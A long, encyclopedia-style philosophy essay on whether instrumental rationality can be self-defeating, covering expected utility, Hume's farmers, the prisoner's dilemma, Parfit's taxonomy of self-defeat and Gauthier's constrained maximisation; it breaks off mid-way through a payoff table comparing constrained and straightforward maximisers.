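# Whether instrumental rationality can be self-defeating, and whether agents should be instrumentally rational

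## What instrumental rationality asks of an agent

Instrumental rationality is taking the means that serve one's ends, whatever those ends are. Almost everyone who writes about practical rationality, the rationality of choice and action, counts it as an indispensable part of the subject, and some philosophers think it is the whole. But in some cases it seems to fail on its own terms, because an agent that takes the best means to its ends at every choice ends up with less of what it wanted than a different sort of agent would have got. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), the philosopher David Gauthier dates his first argument of this kind to 1975. Derek Parfit opened *Reasons and Persons* (1984) with a chapter on theories that defeat themselves. Michael Bratman's book on intention (1987) and Edward McClennen's on choices made in sequence (1990) bear on the same problem.

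Way, in *Instrumental Rationality*, gives the example of someone who decides to give up smoking. It would be rational for her to stop buying cigarettes and spend less time around smokers, and irrational to take no means to quitting. An exact requirement is harder to state. On the account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), an agent is incoherent if she intends an end, believes that she will achieve it only if she now intends a certain means, and does not intend that means. An agent who avoids this combination has means-end coherence.

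The fussy wording blocks counterexamples. The agent must think the means is necessary, because a person who intends to go to Alaska but does not intend to fly there may be planning to go by sea. She must also think that intending the means is necessary. A dentist about to pull a tooth believes that she will cause pain, but she can pull the tooth without intending the pain, whereas she will not pull it without intending to use her instruments. Finally, she must think the intention is necessary now. A first-year doctoral student need not yet intend to hand in the final paperwork if she trusts herself to intend it when the time comes. Under these conditions, outright incoherence may be quite rare, as the philosopher Joseph Raz noted.

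An agent can also be coherent in pursuing a terrible end. A madman who wants a nuclear war, knows that pressing a certain button will start one, and intends to press it is coherent. Few people would conclude that he ought to press it, and philosophers disagree about whether coherence alone gives anyone a reason to act.

### Expected utility

Means-end coherence leaves most practical questions open. It applies where an agent has settled on an end and thinks some means indispensable, and ordinary choices are seldom like that. People have several ends at once and several ways of pursuing each, with no guarantee that any of them will work. Expected utility theory is the fuller theory for such cases. A utility is a number that measures how strongly the agent prefers an outcome, and the expected utility of an option is the value of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

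$$EU(A) = \sum_{o} P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

Here $P_A(o)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ if the agent chooses option $A$, and $U(o)$ is the utility of that outcome. According to the theory, the agent should choose an option with the highest expected utility.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. She values being dry but carrying an umbrella at 5, whether or not it rains, getting wet at 0, and being dry with her hands free at 10.

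- Take the umbrella: 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5
- Leave it at home: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4

So she should take the umbrella. This advice depends on how much she prefers one outcome to another, not just on how she ranks them. If getting wet were worth 2, carrying the umbrella 4 and staying dry without it 8, her ranking would be the same as before, but taking the umbrella would score 4 and leaving it 4.4, so she should leave it.

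The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), which covers rival theories, describes expected utility as "the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality". Its challengers point to infinite values, goods that are hard to compare, imprecise probabilities and risk aversion. The puzzles about self-defeat arise even with small finite numbers and agents who know exactly what situation they are in, so they do not depend on any of these difficulties.

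Neither means-end coherence nor expected utility theory requires selfish ends. In *Parfit's Ethics*, Chappell distinguishes instrumental rationality from what Parfit called the self-interest theory, the view that each person has most reason to do whatever would make his own life go best. In one of Parfit's cases, a man who knows the facts and is thinking clearly chooses a painful death to save several other people, because this is what he most wants to do. The self-interest theory implies that his choice is irrational, but by the instrumental standard it is an effective means to one of his ends. An agent might also care nothing for its own interests. So when philosophers say that a rational agent ends up "worse off", the phrase should mean that the agent's own ends are less well achieved.

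### Two farmers

The best-known example of the problem is much older than the theory. In *A Treatise of Human Nature*, the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume describes two neighbours whose corn ripens a day apart. Each would benefit from the other's help with the harvest, but neither has any kindness for the other or expects a favour to be returned. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) reproduces the passage, which ends with the remark that "both of us lose our harvests for want of mutual confidence and security".

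Gauthier retells the story with the loopholes closed. His farmers, here called Anna and Ben, each do better if they bring in both harvests together. Anna's crop will be ready next week and Ben's in a fortnight. We would normally expect Anna to return Ben's help for the sake of next year's harvest or her reputation in the district. But she is selling her farm and retiring to Florida, where she is unlikely to meet any of her neighbours again. She also has no feeling for Ben that would make her reluctant to take advantage of him. And she cannot fool him, because she is a poor deceiver, he is a good judge of sincerity, and he can work through her situation as well as she can.

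Some illustrative payoffs make the structure plain:

| What happens | Anna gets | Ben gets |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody helps | 5 | 5 |
| Both help | 8 | 8 |
| Ben helps, Anna does not return it | 10 | 0 |
| Ben does not help, Anna helps him anyway | 0 | 10 |

Suppose that Anna and Ben both maximise act by act, meaning that each always chooses the act they then expect to serve their ends best. We can work out what they will do by starting with the last choice and reasoning back to the first, a method game theorists call backward induction. Anna chooses last, in a fortnight's time. If Ben has helped her, her own crop is already in, and she finishes with 8 if she helps him and 10 if she stays at home. If he has not helped her, she finishes with 0 if she helps him and 5 if she stays at home. Either way, she stays at home. Ben chooses a week earlier and knows all of this. He will finish with 0 if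 he helps Anna and 5 if he does not, so he does not help. Both farmers harvest alone and get 5 each, although they could have had 8 each by helping each other.

The bargain fails because Ben is certain that Anna won't return his help. Neither farmer has miscalculated, and Anna isn't being greedy in a way that she could regret and correct, since she would gladly settle for 8. If Ben thought there was a 70 per cent chance that she would return his help, the expected utility of helping would be 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 0 = 5.6, which is more than 5, so he would help her next week. On these payoffs, any probability above 62.5 per cent would be enough. Anna would have had help with her harvest if she had been less predictable, or if Ben had wrongly believed that she was sentimental.

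The problem has little to do with selfishness. Suppose that Anna gives every dollar she makes to a hospital and Ben gives every dollar to a school. Both are entirely unselfish, but the same reasoning applies. It fails only if they share an end. If both gave to the same hospital, then after Ben had helped Anna, the hospital would get $16,000 if she helped him in return and $10,000 if she didn't, so she would help him. Gauthier makes the general point when he allows an agent's concerns to be as unselfish as one likes but sets aside agents who all simply want the world to go as well as possible. Fully informed agents of that sort would plausibly agree about which outcomes were better, and his problem arises only among people who disagree.

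### The prisoner's dilemma

If the farmers must choose at the same moment, and neither can see what the other is doing, they face a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Historians usually credit the dilemma to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who worked on it at the Rand Corporation in 1950. The mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the prison story, in which the police hold two suspects in separate cells. If one confesses while the other stays silent, the one who confessed goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both are convicted but get early parole. If both stay silent, both get token sentences on a lesser charge. Using the same numbers as in the farmers' case, freedom is worth 10, a token sentence 8, early parole 5 and the long sentence 0.

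If the other prisoner stays silent, a prisoner gets 10 by confessing and 8 by staying silent. If the other confesses, she gets 5 by confessing and 0 by staying silent. Confessing *strictly dominates* silence, which means that it is better whatever else turns out to be true. She doesn't need to estimate how likely the other is to stay silent, because confessing has the higher expected utility at any probability, provided that her choice doesn't affect that probability. The same holds for the other prisoner, so both confess and get 5, when they would each have got 8 if both had stayed silent. The game is "one-shot", meaning that they play it only once. If they were going to meet again, each could later reward or punish the other for this choice, and the reasoning would be different.

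The two stories differ in a way that matters a great deal for the question of self-defeat, although they have the same payoffs and are often told as one. Confessing is dominant for each prisoner. Ben has no dominant option. He would help if he expected Anna to help in return, and he refuses because of what he knows about her. If a prisoner became the kind of person who keeps silent, her partner would still confess and she would drop from 5 to 0. If Anna became the kind of person who returns help, and Ben could see it, she would go from 5 to 8. Anna is therefore worse off because of her own rationality, while each prisoner is worse off because of the other's.

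One might reply that Anna has still done as well as she can, given the sort of person she is. Someone who was warmer, better at hiding her intentions, or owned a combine harvester would have done better, but that is no criticism of Anna's reasoning. Gauthier objects that being rational, unlike lacking talent, does not limit what a person can do. A rational person chooses among the acts open to her on the basis of her reasons, and Anna could return Ben's help. If her reasons come from her ends, it should be surprising that acting successfully on them serves her ends less well. The reply is not obviously hopeless, but the burden of proof seems to fall on anyone who treats good reasoning as a kind of handicap.

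### Acts, intentions, dispositions and ways of deliberating

It is hard to say what has gone wrong for Anna without asking what "rational" describes. In its simplest use, it describes an act. Returning Ben's help in a fortnight is an act, and when the time comes, it leaves Anna with 8 instead of 10.

The word can also describe an intention. Suppose that Anna could sincerely intend, today, to return the help, and that Ben could see that she did. He would then help her, and even after paying him back she would have 8 in place of 5. The intention is worth 3 to her although the act she would be intending costs her 2. (Whether she can form it, knowing what she will have reason to do later, is a further problem.)

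A disposition is a standing tendency to choose in a certain way in certain circumstances, such as a tendency to repay anyone who has helped. Because it covers many occasions, its value depends on their combined results and on how other people treat someone who has it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on instrumental rationality warns that a reason to have a disposition is not by itself a reason to act on it on every occasion.

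Finally, there are ways of deliberating, the methods by which agents arrive at their choices. Anna's method is to compare her options by what each will bring her from now on. According to Gauthier, deliberation can be rational in its outcome, when it leads to the rational act, or in its manner, when it proceeds by weighing the considerations that make the act rational. Having one without the other can be harmless, as when a rule of thumb gets a busy person to the right answer faster than a full calculation would. The farmers' case is more disturbing, because Anna loses Ben's help precisely because her method reliably picks out the act that is best for her at the time.

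Most of the dispute is about how these four are related. Some philosophers hold that an act is rational if it best serves the agent's ends at the time. On this view, if a disposition to act otherwise would make the agent's life go better, it may be rational to acquire the disposition but still irrational to act on it. Others, including Gauthier, first judge a way of deliberating by all the consequences of having it, including how other people respond, and then count whatever acts it selects as rational. Expected utility alone cannot settle the dispute, because one can calculate it for a single act or for a lifelong disposition, and in Anna's case the two calculations lead to different conclusions.

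Can instrumental rationality be self-defeating, so that an agent who has it and makes no mistakes achieves its ends less well than it would have without it? If so, is that a reason not to be instrumentally rational?

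## The ways a theory of rationality can defeat itself

Anna ends up with 5 instead of 8 because of what she is like, and the prisoners because of what they both do. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) distinguished these two kinds of failure and argued that neither refutes the self-interest theory, or S. S is narrower than instrumental rationality because it fixes the end that a rational person must have. But much of the argument depends only on an agent having some end and keeping it, so it also applies to agents with lasting ends of any kind.

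The charge of self-defeat is attractive because critics can make it without a rival theory, using only the aims that S already contains. If they objected instead that S is too selfish, they would first have to defend a view about selfishness.

### Four kinds of self-defeat

Parfit uses T to stand for any theory about what people should do, and calls the aims it gives them their T-given aims. A person successfully follows T when he does the act, of all those open to him, that best achieves his T-given aims. Parfit distinguishes the ways T can be self-defeating by whether people achieve these aims less well because they successfully follow T or only because they try to, and by whether this takes one person or several.

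| T is self-defeating | when this is true | Example |
|---|---|---|
| indirectly, individually | If someone tries to achieve his T-given aims, he achieves them less well on the whole | A man would be happier if he cared most about something other than his happiness |
| indirectly, collectively | If several people try to achieve their T-given aims, they achieve them less well | Everyone becomes an impartial do-gooder, and the world loses most of its happiness |
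| directly, individually | It is certain that if someone successfully follows T, he thereby achieves his own T-given aims less well than if he had not | A man whose politics will change pays for both sides of the same fight |
| directly, collectively | It is certain that if all the members of a group successfully follow T, they thereby make each member's T-given aims worse achieved than if none had | The prisoner's dilemma |

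The do-gooders come from Parfit's discussion of consequentialism, the family of moral theories whose one ultimate aim is that outcomes be as good as possible. Most human happiness comes from acting on strong particular desires, such as love for certain people or the wish to do one's work well. People who always tried to improve the world as a whole would seldom act on these desires, and the total loss of happiness could be enormous even if each act did as much good as it could.

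The word "certain" in the last two definitions excludes coordination problems. Suppose two people with the same aim must each choose option 1, 2 or 3. If both choose 1, they get the third-best outcome, and either would make things worse by switching alone. They would do best if one chose 2 and the other chose 3. When both choose 1, they have successfully followed their theory but still done badly. But they would also have followed it successfully if they had reached the best outcome, so Parfit says the theory is indeterminate here, not self-defeating. In *Embracing self-defeat in normative theory*, Fullhart (2023) uses a wider definition that includes these cases, and calls such theories possibly directly self-defeating.

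Parfit argues that S cannot be directly self-defeating for one person acting alone. S gives a person the same aim at every moment, that his whole life go as well as possible. If his acts together achieve this aim, each must have been the best act available to him, given the others. So he never has to act against S to have the best life, and it cannot be certain that following S will prevent him from having it.

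This argument fails for theories that give an agent different aims at different times. Fullhart discusses the present-aim theory, on which an agent should satisfy the preferences he has now, and borrows a case about a Russian nobleman. At 20 the nobleman is fervently left-wing, and he knows that by middle age he will be just as fervently right-wing. He can sign a binding contract today that will send $50,000 of a later inheritance to left-wing causes. At 60 he will be able to give another $50,000 to right-wing causes. At each age, donating best satisfies his current preferences, whatever he does at the other age. But the two donations cancel out, and at both ages he would prefer making neither to making both.

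Instrumental rationality serves whatever ends an agent has. If that means the ends she has now, and she expects them to change, she can be in the nobleman's position, and the argument that defends S does not apply to her.

### Kate

Kate is a writer whose strongest desire is to write the best books she can. This desire makes her work rewarding, but it also drives her to work until she collapses with exhaustion and is severely depressed for a while. Kate is a hedonist about self-interest, which means she thinks that happiness is what makes her life go well. She knows that if she worked less hard, her books would be slightly worse and she would be happier, so when she overworks, she believes that she is doing what is worse for her. But she would reliably stop only if she cared much less about her books, and then her work would bore her, which would be even worse for her.

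Parfit calls a person never self-denying if he never does what he believes will be worse for him. Such a person need not be selfish or always thinking about himself, and he can help a friend out of love as long as helping does not make his own life go worse. Kate would be worse off if she were never self-denying, even if she then made no mistakes about her interests. This distinguishes her from a thief who steals whenever he thinks he can get away with it and keeps misjudging the risk. He also does badly by pursuing his own good, but he does so through incompetence, and people following a theory badly is not a flaw in the theory.

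Someone who thinks a good life consists in fulfilling one's strongest desires might deny that Kate harms herself, since she wants better books more than anything else. Parfit offers that reader another case, in which a driver leaves a traveller stranded in the desert because the traveller cannot lie and would not pay for the lift afterwards.

### Evidence that aiming at happiness backfires

Parfit thought that most people, like Kate, would be worse off for most of their lives if they were never self-denying. He also remarked that hedonists have long known that happiness is harder to achieve when one aims at it, and psychologists have since tested something close to this.

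In *The Pursuit and Assessment of Happiness Can Be Self-Defeating*, Schooler, Ariely and Loewenstein (2003) played people Stravinsky's *The Rite of Spring*. They asked some listeners to try to make themselves as happy as possible and others just to listen. Those who tried to be happy ended up less happy than the others. The experiment tested only one instruction and one piece of music, which is not obviously cheerful, so it provides little evidence about people who pursue happiness over a lifetime.

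Iyengar, Wells and Schwartz (2006), in *Doing Better but Feeling Worse*, followed people for longer. In the autumn of their final year, students filled in a questionnaire that measured how far they sought the best option instead of settling for one that was good enough. The researchers then tracked their job search. Students who strongly tended to seek the best option (maximisers) found jobs with starting salaries 20 per cent higher than other students' salaries, but they were less satisfied with those jobs and felt worse throughout the search. The cause is unclear because the researchers did not assign students to maximise, and people who are prone to dissatisfaction may simply search harder. Whether the maximisers did badly also depends on what they wanted, since a graduate who cared only about money did well.

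In *Can Seeking Happiness Make People Unhappy?*, Mauss, Tamir, Anderson and colleagues (2011) report a survey and an experiment, both with women only. In the survey, women who valued happiness more reported being less happy, but only if their lives were fairly free of stress. In the experiment, the researchers led some of the women to value happiness more and then induced a happy or a sad mood. Those women responded less positively than a control group to the happy induction, but no differently to the sad one. Their disappointment at not feeling happier accounted for the difference.

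Mauss and other colleagues later revised this picture (Zerwas, Ford, John and colleagues 2024). *Unpacking the Pursuit of Happiness* used surveys, daily diaries and follow-ups over time with 1,815 people. It distinguished aspiring to happiness, which means treating it as a very important goal, from being concerned about it, which means judging how happy one is. Only concern was associated with lower well-being. In the diaries, concerned people had more bad feelings about their own feelings during pleasant events, which partly explained the association. If this is right, wanting to be happy is fairly harmless, and the harm comes from judging how happy one is. This conclusion is weaker than the old hedonists' saying, and it fits Kate less well, because her problem would be the strength of her desires, not how often she examined them.

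All this evidence bears only on indirect self-defeat. The experiments measure what happens to people who try to be happy, or who have a certain disposition, not to people who succeed in doing what would make them happiest. On the hedonist version of S, a listener who noticed that trying to be happy was spoiling the music would have a reason to stop trying.

### Why S does not fail in its own terms

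That last point is the key to Parfit's defence of S, which one can set out in steps:

1. Under S, each person has one ultimate aim: that his life go as well as possible for him.
2. For many people, being never self-denying would make their lives go worse than some other disposition they could have.
3. So for these people S is indirectly self-defeating.
4. A theory fails in its own terms only if the bad effects come from people doing what the theory requires, or having the dispositions it requires them to have.
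5. S does not require these people to be never self-denying. What a person has most reason to do includes changing his own motives when that would be best for him, so S requires them to acquire or keep the better disposition if they can.
6. So the bad effects do not come from meeting the requirements of S, and S does not fail in its own terms.

The argument depends mostly on step 5, which at first looks false because it has S requiring people to get rid of a disposition, that of someone who is never self-denying, that S itself counts as supremely rational. Parfit answers by distinguishing a formal aim from a substantive one. Every theory of rationality gives people the formal aim of being rational, but S also has a distinctive substantive aim, a life that goes well. Being rational is part of that substantive aim only if it makes one's life go better. For a hedonist, rationality is a mere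 means, but a mere means can still be important, as clinging to a rock is when it keeps someone from drowning.

One might still object that believing S harms people, since it causes them never to be self-denying. Parfit replies that if they can change this disposition, they are disobeying S by keeping it. Similarly, a doctor who tells a patient to move to a healthier climate is not at fault if the patient refuses and dies.

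The harder case is people who can change neither their disposition nor their beliefs. Parfit imagines that Satan makes believing the best theory of rationality, whichever it is, have bad effects by that theory's own standard. Everyone would then be better off believing something else, but the best theory would still be the best. So a belief's bad effects are not enough to refute it.

This seems right as far as it goes, but the comparison is slightly too favorable to S. Satan interferes from outside and could do so with any theory, whereas in the problem cases for S, the harmful disposition is the one that is most rational by S's own standards. Still, anyone who thinks this refutes S must explain why a theory should be judged by the effects of a disposition that it requires people to lose if they can. Some philosophers think Parfit conceded too much. Crisp (2013), in *Are egoism and consequentialism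 self-refuting?*, concludes that neither theory, properly stated, is even indirectly self-defeating.

### Schelling's robber

A theory that does not fail by its own standard can still be unacceptable. S implies that Kate should keep motives that will lead her to act irrationally, which might seem absurd however S is defended. Parfit replies with a story he calls Schelling's Answer to Armed Robbery, after the economist Thomas Schelling, whose book *The Strategy of Conflict* suggests the solution.

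A robber breaks into a man's house and hears him calling the police, who cannot arrive in less than fifteen minutes. The robber threatens to start shooting the man's children, one by one, unless he opens his safe and hands over his gold within five minutes. The man sees that giving in would be irrational. He and his children could tell the police the make and number of the robber's car, so the robber would probably take the gold and kill them all. Ignoring the threat would also be irrational, because the robber may well kill one child to show that he is serious. But the man has a drug that makes people very irrational for a short time, and he swallows some before the robber can stop him. Soon he is reeling about the room and saying, "Go ahead. I love my children. So please kill them." The robber tries torture, and the man begs him to continue. Because neither threats nor pain will now make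 the man open the safe, and he is less likely to note down the car's number, the robber can only flee.

While the drug lasts, the man acts irrationally on any account and may hurt himself or his children. But he has no gun, so this risk is small compared with the risk that the robber will kill the whole family. Taking the drug is therefore rational on any plausible theory, not just on S. Parfit calls this rational irrationality. The case shows that an acceptable theory can require people to make themselves act in ways that the theory counts as irrational. It also counts against the principle that if it is rational to acquire a motive and irrational to lose it, acting on it cannot be irrational. Gauthier denies that acting on certain useful dispositions is irrational, and Parfit returned to the dispute in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001).

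### Can anyone always avoid acting irrationally?

S has a more awkward consequence, which is that Kate cannot avoid acting irrationally. If she makes herself never self-denying, that act is irrational because it is worse for her. If she keeps her love of her books, she will sometimes act irrationally by overworking. Yet it is natural to think that "ought" implies "can", and that a theory should not demand the impossible.

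Parfit gives Kate several replies. One is that the claim that she ought to have stopped work at six requires only that she could have stopped if her desires had been different, and she could. If it required that she could have stopped with exactly the desires she had, nobody whose desires cause their acts could ever act wrongly or irrationally. Another reply is that Kate's acts are irrational but Kate is not, since she acts on motives that it would be irrational for her to lose, though if people can always resist their desires by an effort of will, she must admit to being irrational in a very weak sense. The last reply is that the man with the drug is also trapped, since refusing the drug would be irrational and taking it guarantees irrational behaviour. This is true on any plausible theory, so it cannot be a special objection to S.

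In *Is the Self-Interest Theory Self-Defeating?* (1996), Mintoff defends the objection that the self-interest theory (S) sometimes leaves people unable to avoid acting irrationally, and argues that each of Parfit's responses to it is inadequate.

The appeal to the robber looks like the most vulnerable of the replies. The man has made himself unable to respond to reasons for a quarter of an hour, so one could say that his ravings are not choices and therefore not irrational in the sense that matters. Nobody can say that about Kate, who sits at her desk at midnight, clear-headed and believing that she has most reason to go to bed. A defender of S can point out that she is free to go to bed on any given night. But she cannot have the motives that are best for her and also go to bed every time. So S never requires an impossible act, but it does set a standard that she cannot meet over a whole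 life. That is no fault if a theory of rationality is only meant to rank acts from better to worse, but it is more serious if the theory is meant to give people a way of living that they could follow without criticism.

### Theories that nobody should believe

If Kate could change her motives only by changing her beliefs about what is rational, S would imply that she should stop believing S. Parfit calls a theory self-effacing when it implies that everyone should make themselves believe some other theory.

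In his example, cheap and accurate lie detectors make it impossible to deceive anyone, so people make bargains only with those who will keep their promises even when doing so is worse for them. Being trustworthy is therefore better for each person. Suppose also that people can become trustworthy only if they believe that it is rational to keep a promise even when breaking it would be better for them. Then S implies that everyone should acquire this belief, perhaps by hiring a hypnotist. The hypnotist would also have to make his clients forget that they hired him, because few people could keep a belief if they remembered acquiring it this way.

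If the plan worked, nobody would still believe S. But each person would have done what S required and would be better off for it, so S would be self-effacing without being self-defeating. Parfit does not think this is an objection to S. Nothing guarantees that the true theory of rationality is also the best one to believe.

The usefulness of the new belief also would not show that it was correct. If S is true, the belief is false because it contradicts S. If S is false, the fact that S favours the belief is no evidence for it.

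Parfit raises a practical danger of self-effacement in discussing consequentialism. People who have forgotten why they adopted a belief will not revise it when it stops being useful. If circumstances changed and their new moral code began to make nuclear war more likely, they would have no reason under that code to abandon it. He suggests that a few people should keep believing the old theory, keep evidence of how everyone else had changed their own beliefs, and speak up only in an emergency.

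### When everyone follows the theory

None of this helps the prisoners, because their acts cause the harm. S is directly collectively self-defeating whenever each person can either give himself a smaller benefit or give others a larger one, and nobody's choice affects anyone else's. Parfit thought such cases were rare between two people, who usually meet again and can return favours or hold grudges. They are very common in large groups. Suppose each of 1,000 villagers can pay $100 towards a flood wall, and every $100 buys $500 worth of protection, which the village shares equally. A villager who pays gets back only 50 cents' worth of protection, so she is $99.50 better off if she keeps her money, whatever the others do. But if they all keep their money, there is no wall, and each villager misses out on $500 worth of protection that would have cost her $100.

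So if all the villagers successfully follow S, each does worse by the standard of S than if none had. Parfit nevertheless denies that this refutes S, because S is a theory of individual rationality. It is about what each villager has most reason to do, and it is correct about that by its own standard, because her life goes better if she keeps her money, whatever the others do. The bad result comes from a thousand villagers each correctly following S. S would fail by its own standard only if it were also meant as a theory of what the villagers should do together.

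Morality, on the other hand, does seem meant to answer the question of how everyone should act. Fullhart quotes Parfit's remark that "morality is essentially a collective code", which has to be acceptable as an answer to that question. This is a problem for common-sense morality, which gives parents special duties to their own children. Suppose that each of two parents can either give her own child a small benefit or give the other's child a larger one. If both put their own child first, both do their duty, but both children get less than if each parent had helped the other's child. *Is common-sense morality self-defeating?* (Parfit, 1979) proposes revising common-sense morality so that parents do what would best achieve their aims if all of them did it.

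Fullhart thinks that direct self-defeat is never, by itself, a reason to reject a theory. He first considers the objection that a self-defeating theory contradicts itself, because it implies both that each prisoner ought to confess and that the two of them ought to stay silent. He replies that the first judgement compares one prisoner's options while the other's choice stays fixed, whereas the second compares the options open to the pair.

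A prisoner can still act on only one of these judgements, and Fullhart argues that it should be the first. He imagines 100,000 people living under a dictatorship that controls them with electric bracelets. The bracelets stop working for a few minutes, which leaves no time for anyone to consult anyone else. The people can overthrow the regime if everyone takes their bracelet off, but if anyone doesn't, the revolt will fail and those who did will be tortured for years and then executed. It would be best for all of them to take off their bracelets, but each person should keep hers on. She knows that in a crowd of that size somebody will lose his nerve, and she would be ignoring this if she reasoned only about what the crowd could do together.

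Fullhart allows that moral theories may have to meet a special collective test, but he denies that this settles what anyone ought to do all things considered. Temkin (2016), in *On the Nature and Structure of Self‐Interest, Morality and Practical Reasoning*, challenges Parfit's contrast in a different way. He argues that theories like consequentialism, which give everyone the same aims, may also be seriously self-defeating, depending on the nature of the good. Parfit's contrast relies on the idea that such theories cannot be directly self-defeating.

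Both defences of S in the prisoner's dilemma rest on the assumption that the agent can't influence the other person's choice. This is fair for prisoners in separate cells, but Ben's choice depends on how Anna is disposed to act. By Parfit's classification, her loss is individual and indirect. He would advise her to become trustworthy if she can, and to accept that she will be acting irrationally when she helps Ben with his harvest.

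## Gauthier's constrained maximisation

Gauthier would also advise Anna to become the kind of person who returns help, but he denies that she would then be acting irrationally when she brought in Ben's harvest. He first argued this in "Reason and Maximization" (1975), though most of his critics discuss the version in chapter VI of *Morals by Agreement* (1986). In both works, he argues that an agent that could choose its own disposition, and chose the one that would best serve its ends, would stop maximising act by act, at least when dealing with certain other agents.

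Gauthier is answering the Foole, a character in Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* who sees why people make agreements but not why they should keep them when they would gain more by breaking them. The Foole is what Gauthier calls a straightforward maximiser, an agent that chooses each act to maximise its own utility. The alternative is a constrained maximiser, an agent disposed to cooperate with others it expects to cooperate, even when defecting would bring it greater utility. Cooperating means doing one's part in an arrangement that benefits everyone, such as staying silent in the prisoner's dilemma, and defecting means not doing it.

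### When a constrained maximiser cooperates

Mintoff's *Rational Intention, Rational Action* (1993) quotes Gauthier's full definition, which has two parts. A constrained maximiser is prepared to take part in a joint strategy, a plan that assigns an act to each person, if everyone following it would leave her at least as well off as everyone maximising separately, and would bring her close to a fair share of the benefits. She actually does her part if, given how likely the others are to do theirs, she expects to do better than she would if nobody cooperated. Gauthier has an elaborate theory of fair shares, but in the prisoner's dilemma the obvious bargain is for both prisoners to stay silent.

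She is constrained because she compares cooperating with a world in which nobody cooperates, rather than with what she could get by defecting now. With the prisoners' payoffs, she needs the same assurance that Ben did, a chance above 62.5 per cent that the other will cooperate. At 70 per cent she stays silent, even though her expected payoff is 5.6 from silence and would be 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 5 = 8.5 from confessing.

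A constrained maximiser does not cooperate unconditionally, and she never knowingly gives straightforward maximisers the chance to exploit her in a two-person dilemma. She also differs from a Foole with a longer time horizon, and Gauthier insists that her disposition is "not straightforward maximization in its most effective disguise". A shopkeeper who is honest only because it attracts customers will cheat on the day before she retires, whereas a constrained maximiser will still deal fairly with an honest customer that day.

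Taken literally, the definition does not guarantee that two constrained maximisers will cooperate, even if each knows exactly what the other is like. Each will cooperate if she expects the other to, and each knows this about the other. But Mintoff points out that this does not settle what either will expect, so both may wait for the other and never start. One could instead define a constrained maximiser as someone who cooperates with constrained maximisers, but that definition would be circular. The philosopher Richmond Campbell suggested identifying cooperative people by some independent feature, such as being ready to return help already received. A constrained maximiser would have this feature and would cooperate with anyone else who had it. Anna does not face this problem, because she does not have to act until she knows whether Ben has helped her.

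### Transparent agents

Gauthier begins with agents whose dispositions are transparent, or visible to everyone. (Computer programs that can read each other's code come fairly close.) The Foole might argue that because defecting is dominant, he can only gain by being a straightforward maximiser. Gauthier replies that the Foole wrongly treats the others' behaviour as fixed. Their behaviour depends on the disposition they see in him, and constrained maximisers will not cooperate with someone they can see is going to defect.

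Correcting the mistake reverses the conclusion. With the prisoners' payoffs, a straightforward maximiser gets 5 from everyone he meets. A constrained maximiser gets 8 from other constrained maximisers and 5 from everyone else. If a share *r* of the people she meets are constrained maximisers, she expects 5 + 3*r*, which is more than 5 unless she is the only one, in which case it is exactly 5.

In his 1975 essay, Gauthier extends the conclusion too quickly to people who are harder to read. He argues that a constrained maximiser must expect more than a straightforward maximiser, because she has at least some chance of making and keeping an agreement and the straightforward maximiser has none. Heath (1996), in *A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement*, points out that some chance is not enough. A constrained maximiser who misjudges people will sometimes cooperate with a cheat, so her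 chance of detecting cheats has to be high enough to outweigh this risk. *Self-Subverting Principles of Choice* also concludes that the 1975 attack on straightforward maximisation fails.

### Translucent agents

In *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier replaces this claim with an exact condition. He assumes that people are translucent, which means that others can detect their dispositions better than chance but not with certainty. He also rescales the payoffs so that exploiting someone is worth 1 and being exploited is worth 0. Mutual cooperation is worth $u''$ and mutual defection is worth $u'$, so that $1 > u'' > u' > 0$. The rest of the model consists of three probabilities:

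- $p$ is the chance that two constrained maximisers who meet will recognise each other and cooperate.
- $q$ is the chance that a constrained maximiser who meets a straightforward one will fail to see what he is and let him exploit her.
- $r$ is the share of constrained maximisers in the population.

A constrained maximiser meets another with probability $r$. They get $u''$ each if they recognise each other, and otherwise they both defect and get $u'$. She meets a straightforward maximiser with probability $1 - r$, and then gets 0 if he exploits her and $u'$ if he doesn't. Her expected utility is therefore

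$$r[pu'' + (1-p)u'] + (1-r)(1-q)u' = u' + rp(u''-u') - (1-r)qu'$$

The right-hand side starts from the payoff for mutual defection, adds what she gains from successful cooperation and subtracts what she loses to exploiters.

A straightforward maximiser gets $u'$ from others of his own kind. When he meets a constrained maximiser he gets 1 if he exploits her and $u'$ if she sees through him. So he expects

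$$r[q + (1-q)u'] + (1-r)u' = u' + rq(1-u')$$

Constraint pays if the first total is larger than the second. Subtracting $u'$ from both and dividing by $rq(u''-u')$ gives

$$\frac{p}{q} > \frac{1-u'}{u''-u'} + \frac{(1-r)u'}{r(u''-u')}$$

The left side measures how well people can tell the two kinds apart. The first fraction on the right compares the gain from exploiting someone with the gain from cooperating, both measured from mutual defection. It is always greater than 1 because exploitation brings a larger gain than cooperation. So if constrained maximisers were as likely to trust a cheat as to cooperate with each other, constraint could not be advantageous, however common they were. The second fraction reflects losses to exploiters, and it grows quickly as constrained maximisers become rare.

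In Gauthier's illustration, $u''$ is 2/3 and $u'$ is 1/3, so the payoff from cooperation is halfway between the payoffs from mutual defection and successful exploitation. The first fraction is then 2 and the second is $(1-r)/r$. So $p/q$ must exceed 2 + 1 = 3 if half the population is constrained, and 2 + 9 = 11 if only a tenth is.

Suppose that someone is choosing a disposition, and that constrained maximisers recognise each other 80 per cent of the time and are exploited by straightforward maximisers 20 per cent of the time, so $p/q$ is 4.

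| Share of constrained maximisers | A constrained maximiser expects | A straightforward maximiser expects |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.433 | 0.400 |
| 1/3 | 0.378 | 0.378 |
| 1/10 | 0.300 | 0.347 |

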